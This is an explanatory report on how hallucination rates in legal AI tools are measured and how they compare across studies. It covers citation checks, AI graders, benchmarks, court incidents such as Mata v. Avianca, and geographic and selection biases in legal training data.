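Both rates are also low because a claim does not count as hallucinated if a retrieved passage supports it. The reference answers supported only 49.6% of this system's claims about the GDPR, and retrieved passages supported nearly all the others. Many of those were presumably true details that the reference answer left out, but a claim drawn from a provision that did not apply would also pass, so the method mostly measures source faithfulness rather than factuality. If a tool retrieved Norland's old deposit statute and reported the twenty-one days, this method would record no hallucination.

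Das and colleagues also report a strict rate, which counts only claims that the evidence contradicts, not those that merely lack support. For the same system on the civil code, the strict answer-level rate was 16.6% and the ordinary rate 8.3%, although the strict rate should never be higher if every contradicted claim also counts as unsupported. The strict rate therefore can't be treated as a minimum. Some claims may have contradicted the reference answer but had support in a retrieved passage, and so counted only under the strict rule.

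### AI models as graders

Few research teams have the resources to check thousands of claims by hand, so they use software. Older programs count the words that an answer shares with a reference text. This works badly for law, where "within thirty days" and "within twenty-one days" differ by one word but set different deadlines. Malin and colleagues found in their review that language models usually agree with human judges more closely than other automatic measures do.

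Automated checkers are still unreliable at some of the decisions that matter most. Das and colleagues compared their checker, which ran on a 2023 version of GPT-4, with the labels of a legal expert. About 98% of the claims it extracted were valid. But the expert found seven contradicted claims in the GDPR answers, and the checker caught only one of them while raising nearly 40 false alarms. On the civil code, it caught eight of 24 and raised 25 false alarms. The strict rate depends on correctly identifying contradicted claims. The study used only one expert, so nobody knows how often a second would have agreed.

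Newer models do better when they have the full text of the case. In *When Citations Mislead?*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) tested seven models on 3,396 short claims about decisions of New York's highest court. Each model read the whole opinion and said whether it supported the claim, contradicted it or did not address it. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, was right 97% of the time, although it had helped to prepare the test material. On average, the seven models wrongly accepted 4.3% of the contradicted claims and 15.4% of those the opinion did not address.

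One cause is that the models have learned some law from their training. In one opinion, a court upheld a conviction under section 600(2)(a) of New York's Vehicle and Traffic Law without describing the offence. The test claim described it as "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident", which is what the section covers, and most of the models marked the claim as supported. Demir and Canbaz count this as an error because the words are not in the opinion. Many lawyers would accept the paraphrase, so some of the 15.4% may reflect a strict labelling rule. But models that rely on outside knowledge in this way would also accept a claim that is true of the law in general but missing from the case cited for it.

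A grader's mistakes add noise to the measured hallucination rate, and they can also make a good tool look worse than it is and a bad tool look better. Suppose a grader misses 15.4% of unsupported claims and wrongly rejects 2.2% of supported ones, the averages in this test. If 2% of a tool's claims are unsupported, the measured rate will be about 3.8%, and more than half of the flagged claims will be supported. If 40% are unsupported, the measured rate will be about 35%.

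### Checking the citations in court papers

Researchers who study documents that lawyers and litigants might file often check only the citations. Liu and colleagues based their five types of citation error on real filings, and the types differ in what a checker needs to find them.

| Type of error | Example | What a checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent case | "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", which matches no case | A complete index of cases |
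| Name mismatch | *Tinch v. Video Indus. Servs.*, cited with a number that belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob* | A complete index of cases |
| Wrong page | A point from page 514 of an opinion, cited to page 511 | The opinion, with official page numbers |
| Misquotation | A quotation attributed to *Chambers v. NASCO* that is not in the decision | The full text |
| Misrepresentation | *Blackwell v. Eskin*, cited for a rule about proving defamatory words that it does not contain | The full text and legal judgement |

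To measure how often models make such errors, Liu and colleagues gave 92 drafting prompts to eight successive versions of ChatGPT and checked the roughly 8,000 resulting citations. They counted only non-existent cases and name mismatches, then divided the total by the number of citations. In the Norland reply, this method would count *Dunmore* as an error but not *Harrow*, so the resulting rate is a lower bound.

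A failed lookup does not prove that a case is fake. Liu and colleagues' test briefs included 132 genuine citations that a lookup in CourtListener, a free database, could not find. When they used AI models as checkers, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of these as hallucinated and GPT-5 flagged 25%. A wrong citation can also be a human typing error. The briefs dated from before 2022, and the checkers found more than ten of these errors in them, such as "216 F.3d 659" for "276 F.3d 659".

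Recall is the share of real errors that a checker finds, and precision is the share of its alarms that are right. GPT-5, with search tools, had a recall of 84.4% but a precision of only 40.8%. Anthropic's Claude Code, running the model Opus 4.8, had a recall of 62.8% and a precision of 76.1%. Half of the excerpts drawn from briefs contained planted errors. Errors are presumably rarer in ordinary briefs, so a larger share of the alarms there would be false.

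Wrong page numbers were the hardest to find, largely because free databases often lack the official page numbers. GPT-5 caught 52.8% of the wrong numbers, according to the paper. *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, a summary by Liu, Stammbach and Henderson for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, puts the figure at only 18.2%.

Liu and colleagues also know of more than 1,000 real filings with fabricated citations. This count can't be turned into a rate because nobody knows how many filings people have drafted with AI. The count also leaves out fabricated citations that nobody noticed.

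### What to divide by

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, answers 30 incorrectly and declines to answer 10. Its hallucination rate is 30% of all questions (30/100), 33% of the questions it answered (30/90), or 75% of the questions it failed to answer correctly (30/40). A user can use the first figure to estimate how often to expect a false answer, and the second to judge how far to trust an answer the model gives. The third indicates how often the model gives a false answer instead of declining when it doesn't produce the correct one.

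Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, uses the third on its AA-Omniscience test. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, define the rate as

*i*/(*p* + *i* + *a*)

where *i* is the number of incorrect answers, *p* the number of partly correct ones and *a* the number of questions the model declined. A high rate on this definition need not mean many errors. A model with 90 right answers, nine wrong and one declined has a rate of 90%. A model with 20 right, 20 wrong and 60 declined has a rate of 25%, although it gives more than twice as many false answers. For this reason Jackson and colleagues also publish an index that subtracts wrong answers from right ones and divides by all questions. It gives the first model 81 points out of 100 and the second none.

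The test has 6,000 short questions in six fields, including law. A typical legal question is which Privy Council case of 2020 dealt with remoteness of damage in contract. The models cannot search for the answer and are told to reply only if they are confident. Jackson and colleagues chose another AI model to grade the replies because it agreed with human graders better than three others did. The test therefore measures what a model can recall and whether it refrains from answering when it cannot. A legal research tool built on the same model could do much better or worse.

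On the current version of the test, Artificial Analysis reports the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, for two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon. LFM3-1.7B, a small model, is next at 8%, presumably because it declines most questions it can't answer correctly. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, so it answers at most 21% of the questions incorrectly, whatever its hallucination rate. The highest accuracy was 39% when the test began in November 2025.

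Artificial Analysis normalises its scores for individual fields, so its law scores show how a model compares with others but not how often it is wrong about law. At launch, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, according to Artificial Analysis (2025).

Other studies treat abstention differently. Dahl and colleagues counted a declined question as free of hallucination and kept it in the total, so a model could have lowered its rate by declining more often, but the models seldom declined. Because one of their tools gave incomplete answers to over 60% of the questions, Magesh and colleagues published one rate for all questions and another for direct answers only. On false-premise questions, they marked a refusal as correct if the tool reported that it had found no relevant sources.

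### What the answer leaves out

Suppose a Norland tenant has three defences to eviction and the chatbot explains only one, accurately and with the right citation. Every claim in the answer is true, so its hallucination rate is zero by any of these methods. Magesh and colleagues, for example, coded accurate but incomplete answers as correct.

Das and colleagues measure omission by the share of the reference answer's claims that also appear in the system's answer. On the GDPR questions, the system that combined keyword search with GPT-5 included 78.2% of them. They argue that accuracy matters more in law because a user can recover missing details by searching further. That may be true of a lawyer who knows that there should be other defences, but a tenant without a lawyer has no reason to look for them. Omission also distorts comparisons between tools, because the easiest way to lower an answer-level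 hallucination rate is to say less.

### Why the figures do not form one ranking

The main studies differ in what they ask, what they count and what they divide by.

| Study | Test material | What counts as an error | Divided by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dahl and colleagues, comparison with records | Questions on randomly chosen federal cases | An answer that differs from the record | All questions |
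| Magesh and colleagues | 202 legal research questions | A false statement, or a source that does not support the point | All questions, or direct answers |
| Das and colleagues | 317 questions on two laws | A claim without support in the reference answer or retrieved text | Claims, or answers |
| Liu and colleagues | 92 drafting prompts | A citation to no case, or to a different case | Citations |
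| Jackson and colleagues | 6,000 short questions in six fields | A wrong answer | Questions not answered correctly |

Definitions can be broader still. Hou and colleagues reported in 2024 that about 80% of the machine-written legal analyses they examined contained hallucinations. They counted repetition, informal style and badly formatted citations as hallucinations, which no other study in the table would do. Their figure also came from an AI detector they had tested on only 20 examples.

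Small samples add uncertainty. A rate of 20% on 202 questions has a margin of error of five to six percentage points. Das and colleagues had only five false-premise questions on the civil code, so each answer changed the rate on those questions by 20 points.

Comparisons are more reliable within one study, where every model gets the same questions and the same grader. This also applies to tests for bias, which compare a model's errors on one court or group with its errors on another, but the grader must be equally accurate for both. A checker that relies on a free database will find most famous cases there and miss more of the obscure ones. It would then flag real decisions from minor courts as invented, making the model's hallucination rate for those courts look higher than it is.

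## How often do legal AI tools get the law wrong, in tests and in court?

The usual baseline for commercial legal AI is a 2024 test in which Magesh and colleagues put their 202 questions to GPT-4, a general-purpose model, and to three research tools that search a legal database. Lexis+ AI, from LexisNexis, and Ask Practical Law AI, from Thomson Reuters, each hallucinated on about 17% of the questions. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, also from Thomson Reuters, hallucinated on 33%. GPT-4 hallucinated on 43%, according to *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a study of public defenders.

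The specialist tools did better than GPT-4, but much worse than their makers had advertised. In February 2024, a Thomson Reuters executive said that searching a database first "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero" in the Westlaw tool. According to Magesh and colleagues, no vendor had published evidence for such a claim.

The 17% figure also makes Ask Practical Law AI look more reliable than it was, because the tool refused or gave no proper citation on more than 60% of the questions. At least 42% of its remaining answers contained a hallucination, close to Westlaw's 44%. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of all questions accurately, and its hallucination rate, also excluding incomplete answers, was about 21%.

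In one error, Westlaw cited a nonexistent paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules as making deadlines in bankruptcy cases "jurisdictional", which would mean that a judge cannot excuse a late filing. A 2004 Supreme Court decision on a related rule supports the opposite conclusion. In a trial run before the main test, Ask Practical Law AI received a question that wrongly assumed Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had not joined the decision legalising same-sex marriage. The tool did not correct this mistake and added more false information about the case.

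Magesh and colleagues give several reasons why a database does not prevent such errors. A search can return texts that resemble the question but do not apply, or miss part of an answer that is spread over many opinions, each building on earlier ones. If the question is new, there may be no document that settles it. Even with the right documents, the model has to combine rules and facts from texts that judges wrote for lawyers who already know the background.

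The researchers wrote the questions to find weaknesses, and some rest on false premises that a competent lawyer would seldom hold, so these rates don't measure how often an ordinary query will fail. The Norland lawyer who looks up a well-known statute might do better than the averages suggest. The figures also describe the products as they were in 2024, but a more recent test of the same two publishers' products covers a different task.

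### The law of fifty states

Lawyers and officials sometimes need to know which American states have a particular rule. Both publishers sell tools that they say can survey all fifty states at once. In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) tested these tools on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance. They took the correct answers from a survey by the US Department of Labor, whose attorneys spend more than six months compiling it.

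Lexis+ AI answered 64% of the questions correctly and Westlaw's tool 58%. Answering "yes" every time would have scored 50%, according to the paper. Both commercial products did worse than an ordinary RAG system, a research prototype from an earlier study, which scored between 66% and 70% (the paper gives both figures).

The two tools made opposite mistakes. Westlaw's tool answered "yes" in 91% of the cases where the state did have the rule, but half of its "yes" answers were wrong. Lexis+ AI found only 29% of the rules, though 69% of its "yes" answers were right. For example, Alabama may recover overpaid food stamps from a person's unemployment benefits, but Alaska may not. Westlaw's tool answered "yes" for both states and cited unrelated sections of Alaskan law, while Lexis+ AI left both states off its list.

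The comparison has some weaknesses. Some members of the team had helped develop a rival tool, STARA, which scored 83%. Westlaw's tool accepts only 300 characters of input, against 5,000 for Lexis+ AI, so the researchers had to cut most of the background they gave it. The government's survey was also incomplete. It listed ten states with programmes that let unemployed people draw benefits while starting a business, but STARA found five more that the researchers confirmed.

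After the researchers corrected the survey for such gaps, STARA's score rose from 83% to 92%. They checked only STARA's apparent errors, so nobody knows how much the commercial tools would have gained. But the corrections affected about 9% of the questions, so neither commercial score could have risen by more than about 9 percentage points, and both would still have been below STARA's original score.

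### Eight systems on two European laws

Outsiders cannot inspect a commercial tool's components to see whether the search or the model caused an error, so Das and colleagues built their own systems, combining two search methods with four models. Keyword search ranks passages by the words they share with the question, and semantic search ranks them by similarity of meaning. The models, all now old, were Llama 3.1 8B and Mixtral 8x7B, which anyone can download, and OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5.

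Das and colleagues tested the systems on 317 benchmark questions about the GDPR and Luxembourg's French-language civil code. They also ran six of the systems on 142 questions written by an outside legal expert, half on each law. The table gives the percentage of answers with at least one hallucinated claim.

| Search method and model | GDPR, benchmark | Civil code, benchmark | GDPR, expert's questions | Civil code, expert's questions |
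|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword, Llama 3.1 8B | 29.5 | 45.8 | 42.3 | 40.8 |
| Keyword, Mixtral 8x7B | 20.1 | 41.1 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Keyword, GPT-4 | 30.9 | 15.5 | 18.3 | 9.9 |
| Keyword, GPT-5 | 20.1 | 8.3 | 22.5 | 33.8 |
| Semantic, Llama 3.1 8B | 48.3 | 32.1 | 25.4 | 33.8 |
| Semantic, Mixtral 8x7B | 21.5 | 13.7 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Semantic, GPT-4 | 20.1 | 9.5 | 4.2 | 8.5 |
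| Semantic, GPT-5 | 36.2 | 22.0 | 18.3 | 25.4 |

The effect of the search method depended on the model. On the benchmark, switching from keyword to semantic search cut GPT-4's rate by a third or more on both laws, but nearly doubled GPT-5's rate on the GDPR and more than doubled it on the civil code.

Das and colleagues conclude that the ranking of the systems held up on the expert's questions, but this is roughly true only at the bottom, where the Llama systems stayed. GPT-5 with keyword search had the lowest hallucination rate on the benchmark's civil code questions, at 8.3%, but hallucinated on a third of the expert's. GPT-4 with semantic search did best on the expert's questions about both laws, so anyone choosing from the benchmark alone would probably have chosen the wrong system.

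On the GDPR, the claim-level hallucination rate of GPT-5 with keyword search rose from 1.5% on the benchmark to 7.2% on the expert's questions, so each claim was almost five times as likely to lack support. The answer-level rate rose only from 20.1% to 22.5% because the answers to the expert were much shorter, with 5.2 claims on average instead of 17.9.

Most of the benchmark answers with hallucinations contained a single hallucinated claim, but one answer about the civil code, from GPT-5 with semantic search, contained nine. Some systems also hallucinated often on simple questions. On 24 questions that asked for a plain fact from the civil code, such as a date or a reference, the Llama and Mixtral systems with keyword search each hallucinated in 75% of their answers, while GPT-5 with keyword search did not hallucinate in any.

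### False premises, and who is asking

One benchmark question asked how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry. The GDPR has no such requirement, but many of the systems accepted the premise and built an answer on it. The benchmark has only 13 false-premise questions, and GPT-5 with keyword search did not hallucinate on any of them. The expert wrote many more, including 26 on the GDPR. The same system hallucinated on 31% of the new GDPR questions and 32% of the new civil code questions, so its perfect record on the benchmark was probably luck.

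Legal AI systems can hallucinate more on questions with a false premise than on other questions, depending on the law and the system. On the expert's GDPR questions, all six systems hallucinated more often on false premises than on general research, and GPT-5 with keyword search did so twice as often. On the civil code, Llama with semantic search hallucinated on 19% of general research questions and 55% of false-premise questions, but both GPT-4 systems did slightly better on the false premises.

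Das and colleagues also labelled each benchmark question as one that a legal expert, a public official or an ordinary citizen might ask. Citizens' questions produced fewer hallucinated answers than experts' questions in seven of the eight systems on the GDPR and five of the eight on the civil code. For citizens, these results mostly contradict the researchers' conclusion that questions from non-experts are particularly difficult.

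The three exceptions on the civil code all used keyword search, and two of them were very large. With Llama, the rate was 26% on experts' questions and 80% on citizens', possibly because everyday wording shares fewer terms with the code, so keyword search returns the wrong articles and a weak model makes up what is missing. GPT-5 did better with the same search method, at 12% on experts' questions and 3% on citizens'. However, GPT-4 drafted the questions for all three types of user, and no citizens took part. Real users might cause errors that this test would miss, for example when a tenant leaves out half the facts.

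### Strict and ordinary rates

GPT-4 with semantic search hallucinated in 4.2% of its answers to the expert's GDPR questions, which makes it look like the best system on them. But its strict rate on the same questions, which counts only contradictions, is 18.3%. The strict rate is the higher of the two in ten of the 28 comparisons. The definitions seem to rule this out, and Das and colleagues do not explain it.

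Some contradicted claims may have counted only towards the strict rate because a retrieved passage supported them. An earlier paper on the benchmark by Das and colleagues supports this explanation. Its definition of hallucination excludes any claim that a retrieved passage supports, and its hallucination rates match all sixteen of the later study's ordinary claim-level rates on the benchmark.

The ranking depends on which rate is used. GPT-4 did better than GPT-5 on the expert's questions by the ordinary rate, with either search method, but GPT-5 did better by the strict rate in three of the four comparisons and tied in the other. The study can't show which model a lawyer should prefer until someone checks the answers by hand.

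### Do newer models invent fewer citations?

*From Process to Evidence* (2026) points out that independent tests of legal AI appear slowly while the products change fast. Each test also covers only particular tools and tasks. The best evidence of a trend comes from Liu and colleagues, who tested eight ChatGPT models that had each been the default for free users at some point between late 2023 and late 2025. About 25% of GPT-3.5's citations were invented or had the wrong case name. The rate fell to 1.23% with the best version of GPT-4o, from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1. Chance is unlikely to explain that increase (p = 0.001).

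Newer models also put more citations into each document, which creates more opportunities for error. Suppose a brief contains 20 citations and errors are independent. The chance of at least one bad citation is 22% at an error rate of 1.23% per citation, and 74% at a rate of 6.57%.

Liu and colleagues observe that newer models cite less famous cases. The typical case cited by GPT-3.5 had over 500 citations in other documents, compared with 105 for one version of GPT-4o. Obscurity alone does not account for GPT-5.1's result, because the GPT-4o models cited the most obscure cases and also included the most accurate model. Still, obscure cases should be harder for models to recall, which could contribute to the increase in errors. The study ends with GPT-5.1, and OpenAI has since released the GPT-6 models.

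The best models of late 2026 rarely cite legislation that does not exist. *NitiBench+* (2026) tested 33 models on Thai law, answering from memory. All 13 proprietary models, and two DeepSeek models that anyone can download, invented none or almost none of their citations. Some small models did far worse; Qwen3-8B invented 19.2% of the sections it cited. In the only direct comparison, extra training on legal text helped only a little, lowering GLM 5.3 Flash's rate from 14.9% to 11.1%.

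But this test is easier than citing American cases, because sections of a code run in sequence. In a code of 1,000 sections, any number from 1 to 1,000 refers to a real section, so a model that picks the wrong one still passes. For case law, as with *Dunmore*, a page number chosen in the same way will nearly always be wrong. The results show that the leading models know which Thai laws exist, but they don't show how often the models cite the right one.

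Models from 2026 still have trouble when the right authority is missing. Each question in the test used in *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) quotes a passage from an American court opinion, hides the description of a cited case's holding, and offers five possible holdings plus a "none of these" option. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case, making "none of these" the right answer.

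Gemini 3.8 Flash chose a wrong holding in 38% of the altered questions, GPT-6 Luna in 67%, Claude Haiku 5.5 in 81%, and GPT-4o-mini, an older model, in 86%. The same models rarely chose "none of these" when the correct holding was present, so their errors reflect a tendency to choose a near match over "none of these" rather than just poor performance on the task.

Demir ran the models with very little reasoning, and more powerful models might do better. But if a lawyer asks for a Norland case that lets tenants recover interest and none exists, a model like the ones Demir tested may cite a real case about something else.

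### Errors that reached a court

Unlike a test, which can count every error a model makes, a court sees only the errors that someone files. The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case in which lawyers cited precedents invented by ChatGPT. According to *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database of such incidents, they cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the court and opposing lawyers asked about the decisions, they filed purported copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000, and objected more to their standing by the fake cases than to the original mistake.

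Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a list of cases in which a court has found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material, plus a few in which AI use was alleged but unconfirmed. On 19 October 2026 the list had 2,203 entries, 1,264 of them from that year, according to Demir. Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most involve people representing themselves. But lawyers appear often, and even judges have issued orders with such errors.

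In 933 of the 2,203 entries (42%), someone had cited a real authority for something it does not say. These entries can also include invented cases. The entry for *Mata*, for example, lists ten fabricated cases and seven misrepresented ones.

Court cases have also involved specialist legal AI tools. UNC Law Library cites *United States v. Farris*, a 2026 federal appeals decision from the Sixth Circuit, as an example of hallucination by legal research systems that use RAG. In October 2026, a federal court in New York reviewed filings in *Mercante v. Tarzia* whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

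When just over 400 incidents had been reported worldwide, Afane and colleagues observed that most came from consumer chatbots, not commercial legal platforms. This does not show that the platforms are safer, because people who represent themselves usually have no subscription to Westlaw or Lexis, and for many incidents nobody has identified the tool. To compare the products, one would need to know how many filings people had prepared with each.

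### Why a count of cases is not an error rate

The database has grown quickly. The figures for June and December 2025 come from eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025).

| Date | Cases in the database | Average added per day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June 2025 | 149 | |
| 16 December 2025 | 690 | 2.8 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | 5.0 |
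| 19 October 2026 | 2,203 | 4.8 |

It would be easy to read this as evidence that models got worse until early 2026 and then stopped getting worse. But the number of entries is roughly a product of four things:

entries = *F* × *h* × *d* × *r*

where *F* is the number of filings that people prepare with AI, *h* the share that still contain a hallucination when they reach the court, *d* the share of those in which somebody notices, and *r* the share of those that lead to a decision Charlotin finds. The quality of the model affects only *h*, and so does the care with which people check its work.

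Suppose people in Norland file 10,000 papers with the help of AI in one year. If 2% contain an invented case and 10% of those end up in the database, it gains 20 entries. The next year they file 40,000 papers, 1% contain an invented case, and 15% of those end up in the database, so it gains 60 entries. Yearly additions to the database tripled even though the error rate halved.

No one has measured *F* for real courts, but it is probably rising. Hicks cites a survey from the summer of 2026 in which 96% of summer associates, law students working temporarily at firms, said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. The survey doesn't cover other users, including the people without lawyers who make up most of the database.

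Detection may also have improved. eDiscovery Today doubted that this explained the growth, because better detection should also have turned up many cases from 2023 and 2024. Later figures suggest that it is at least partly responsible. The database gained 1,513 entries between mid-December 2025 and 19 October 2026, but only 1,264 of its entries are from 2026, so about 250 of the additions were from before 2026. Even with better detection, a fake citation missed in 2023 may never come to light, because courts have little reason to reread the briefs in a closed case.

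The entries vary a great deal. Charlotin includes a case in which an electoral court fined a Brazilian lawyer after he filed a fable written with ChatGPT, which has little in common with *Mata*. In a Western Australian case, the court said only that a man representing himself might have used a program such as ChatGPT. Some false citations have nothing to do with AI, and Liu and colleagues mention a 2009 American case that discusses a made-up one. Other trackers use different rules. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, reached 100 British cases in October 2026 by including suspected as well as confirmed ones.

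The database also cannot show which models are improving. Many entries do not name a tool, and "ChatGPT" could mean any of several models with very different error rates. Courts take time to decide, so a decision from October 2026 may concern a brief from the spring, whose author may have used a model that OpenAI has since replaced.

The chance of detection also depends on the type of error. A failed search exposes *Dunmore*, but an opponent has to read *Harrow v. Pell* to find the error. The 42% of entries that involve misused authorities therefore probably understates how common such errors are among all filed hallucinations.

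Counts by country are equally weak evidence about biased training data. On 10 October 2026, 1,492 of the 2,184 cases in the database were American, according to Vaquill, a legal AI company. The United States may have more AI-assisted filings, more published decisions or more people looking for fake citations. Its count could therefore be high even if models learned most from American law and make fewer errors about it as a result. To test whether coverage in the training data affects errors, researchers have to ask the same models comparable questions about different courts and places.

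## In what ways is legal training data biased?

Comparing a model's errors across courts and places is easier if we know which ones its training data cover well. Developers have trained models on several large public collections of legal text, which are mostly American and European. These collections also leave out most legal disputes, because most never produce a published decision.

### Countries, languages and dates

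Many of the other collections draw on Harvard's Caselaw Access Project, whose staff scanned about 40 million pages of American court decisions. According to the project's *What data do we have?*, the collection covers decisions from 1658 to 2020 that courts designated for official publication in books. It leaves out most lower-court decisions and all the parties' filings.

An agreement with Ravel Law, now part of LexisNexis, restricted downloads from the Caselaw Access Project for years, except for four states that had moved from print to digital publication. An ordinary user could download every historical case from Arkansas at once but only 500 cases a day from California. The restrictions ended in March 2024, according to the Library Innovation Lab's *Transitions for the Caselaw Access Project* (2024). Access terms like these can skew a corpus drawn from a balanced archive.

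They also shaped the Pile of Law, a collection of about 256 gigabytes of English legal text from 35 sources. *Pile of Law* (Henderson, Krass and colleagues, 2022) attributes the collection's concentration on the United States to licensing. For example, BAILII, the main free website for British and Irish judgments, forbids users to store copies of them. The collection includes opinions from two Canadian appeal courts, but its American court opinions contain over 300 times as many words. Even the letters of the American founders contain more than twice as many words as the Canadian opinions.

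American law is also unevenly represented. Decisions on veterans' benefits contain roughly twice as many words as the statutes of all the states combined. In each decision, a veteran is asking the government for more money, which is not typical of litigation.

*MultiLegalPile* (Niklaus, Matoshi et al., 2023) is a larger collection that covers 24 languages and 17 jurisdictions. English still makes up over half the words, mainly because the collection includes the Pile of Law. In the part gathered from national sources, all the Portuguese-language case law comes from Brazil, and all the Italian-language cases and statutes come from Switzerland. This creates a spurious correlation between language and country, so a lawyer in Lisbon who asks about Portuguese law might get an answer based on Brazilian law.

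Developers can sample some parts of a collection more heavily than others, so a model may learn from a different mix of text than the collection contains. Niklaus and colleagues did this to stop American English from dominating their models. They found that only about one page in a thousand in mC4, a large general collection of web text, was a legal text. They identified legal pages by looking for references such as "Art. 5" or "§ 8", so they would have missed a page that explained tenants' rights in plain words.

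A large legal collection may also contain little of the kind of law lawyers need. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) lists about 368 billion tokens of legal and administrative text. More than half come from the US Patent and Trademark Office, and only about a tenth from the two main archives of American court decisions. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), another open collection, has 6.7 million American cases from the same two archives. Its British material includes parliamentary debates, where a speaker may describe a bill that never became law.

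The amount of legal text can vary by language even when a law applies equally in several countries. *LEMUR* (2026) gathered 1,174 European Union acts on the environment and found fewer versions in the languages of newer members, such as Croatia and Bulgaria, than in German or Dutch.

Free case-law data also has gaps for recent years. CourtListener, a free American database, collects new decisions from court websites with about 200 automated programs. *Free Law Project Is Scanning America's Case Law* (Palin, 2026) explains that these copies lack official volume and page numbers, which a decision gets only when a publisher prints it. Harvard's scans of the printed books stop in 2018, so Free Law Project, which runs CourtListener, is now scanning the later ones. A model trained on the website copies could learn what a recent case decided without seeing its citation.

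### What developers do not disclose

Training data is better documented for legal models than for most general models, but the largest part may still be described in only one line of a table. *SaulLM-54B & SaulLM-141B* (Colombo, Pires and colleagues, 2024) lists 520 billion tokens of English legal text, of which 400 billion are labelled "Web Data (legal)", with no breakdown by country or date. The named sources include 15 billion tokens from an archive of American decisions and 0.19 billion of UK legislation.

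Developers of general models usually reveal less. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies for openness on a 100-point scale. The average was 40, down from 58 the year before, although the criteria and the list of companies had also changed. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

New laws have led to more documents about training data but not much more detail. The European Union requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, and began enforcing this on 2 August 2026. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), a review by an Irish research group, found that no developer had named the websites it collected text from, although the official template calls for them. Most said they used Common Crawl, a public archive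 of web pages, but didn't say which version. If they had, readers could at least tell whether the pages dated from before or after a change in the law, such as Norland's new deposit deadline in 2022.

The group has since found 80 summaries and listed 46 models that appear to lack one. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* gives GPT-6 Astra a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. Two small models from Pleias, the company behind Common Corpus, got an A+ for both, so a detailed summary is possible. OpenAI and Anthropic filed only broad descriptions under a separate California disclosure law, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026). Outsiders still cannot tell how much text from a particular court went into a leading commercial model.

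### Disputes that never become text

Even a dataset containing every published judgment would be a biased sample of legal disputes. Most disputes end without a judgment, often because the parties settle, and the disputes that reach one differ from the rest.

Priest and Klein (1984), in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, explained why. Suppose a Norland tenant claims $10,000 from a landlord, and a trial would cost each of them $2,000. If the tenant puts her chance of winning at 80%, she expects to gain $6,000 from a trial after costs, so she will not settle for less. If the landlord puts her chance at 30%, he expects a trial to cost him $5,000 and will not pay more. No settlement satisfies both, so they go to court. In general, they do so if

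*p*ₜ − *p*ₗ > *C*/*J*

where *p*ₜ and *p*ₗ are the tenant's and landlord's estimates of her chance of winning, *C* is the combined cost that a settlement would save, and *J* is the sum in dispute. Here the difference is 0.5 and the threshold 0.4.

Now suppose the documents are so clear that both put her chance at 90%. She will take anything above $7,000 and he will pay anything up to $11,000, so they settle. Clear cases therefore settle, and the ones that go to trial are close enough for reasonable people to disagree about. If both sides estimate fairly accurately and have equal amounts at stake, the theory predicts that plaintiffs will win about half of the trials, however strong most claims were to begin with.

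Actual win rates often differ from 50%. *Testing the Selection Effect* (Eisenberg, 1990) rejected the 50% prediction as a general description of civil trials in the US federal courts. *Explaining Deviations from the Fifty-Percent Rule* (Kessler, Meites and Miller, 1996) found that when the theory's assumptions failed, win rates moved away from 50% in the expected direction. For example, a landlord with a thousand tenants has more to lose from a bad precedent than one tenant does. The landlord may settle the claims he would probably lose and fight the others, so landlords would win most of the reported cases. The exact prediction is therefore unreliable, but tried cases are still not a random sample of disputes.

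A tenant might ask a chatbot whether people in her position usually get their deposits back. An answer based on judgments could be faithful to the corpus and still be wrong, because judgments don't record the disputes in which the landlord returned the deposit after one letter.

Publication practices further limit which decisions are in the record. American appeals courts label many of their decisions "unpublished", which usually means they do not bind later courts. Some appear online anyway, but collections built from official books leave unpublished decisions out. Trial courts often decide a motion with a one-line order or a spoken ruling, so even a complete archive of opinions would contain little about routine cases.

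Higher courts dominate elsewhere too. *HUKUKBERT* (2026) describes 27 gigabytes of Turkish legal text, of which 16 are decisions of the Supreme Court of Appeals and less than 2 are rulings of the regional appeal courts. Higher courts settle the hard legal questions, so their decisions are more useful for learning doctrine than for learning what a local judge does with an ordinary deposit claim.

### Famous cases and old law

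Judges quote earlier cases to justify their decisions, so text from a leading case appears again in the opinions that rely on it, and then in briefs, textbooks and news reports. Collections can also hold several copies of one document. CourtListener contains all of the Caselaw Access Project's cases, so a corpus that combines the two may include the same opinion twice. *SaulLM-7B* (2024) reports that its legal sources were "heavily duplicated" before its developers cleaned them. Removing duplicates deletes extra copies of an opinion but leaves the many other opinions that quote it.

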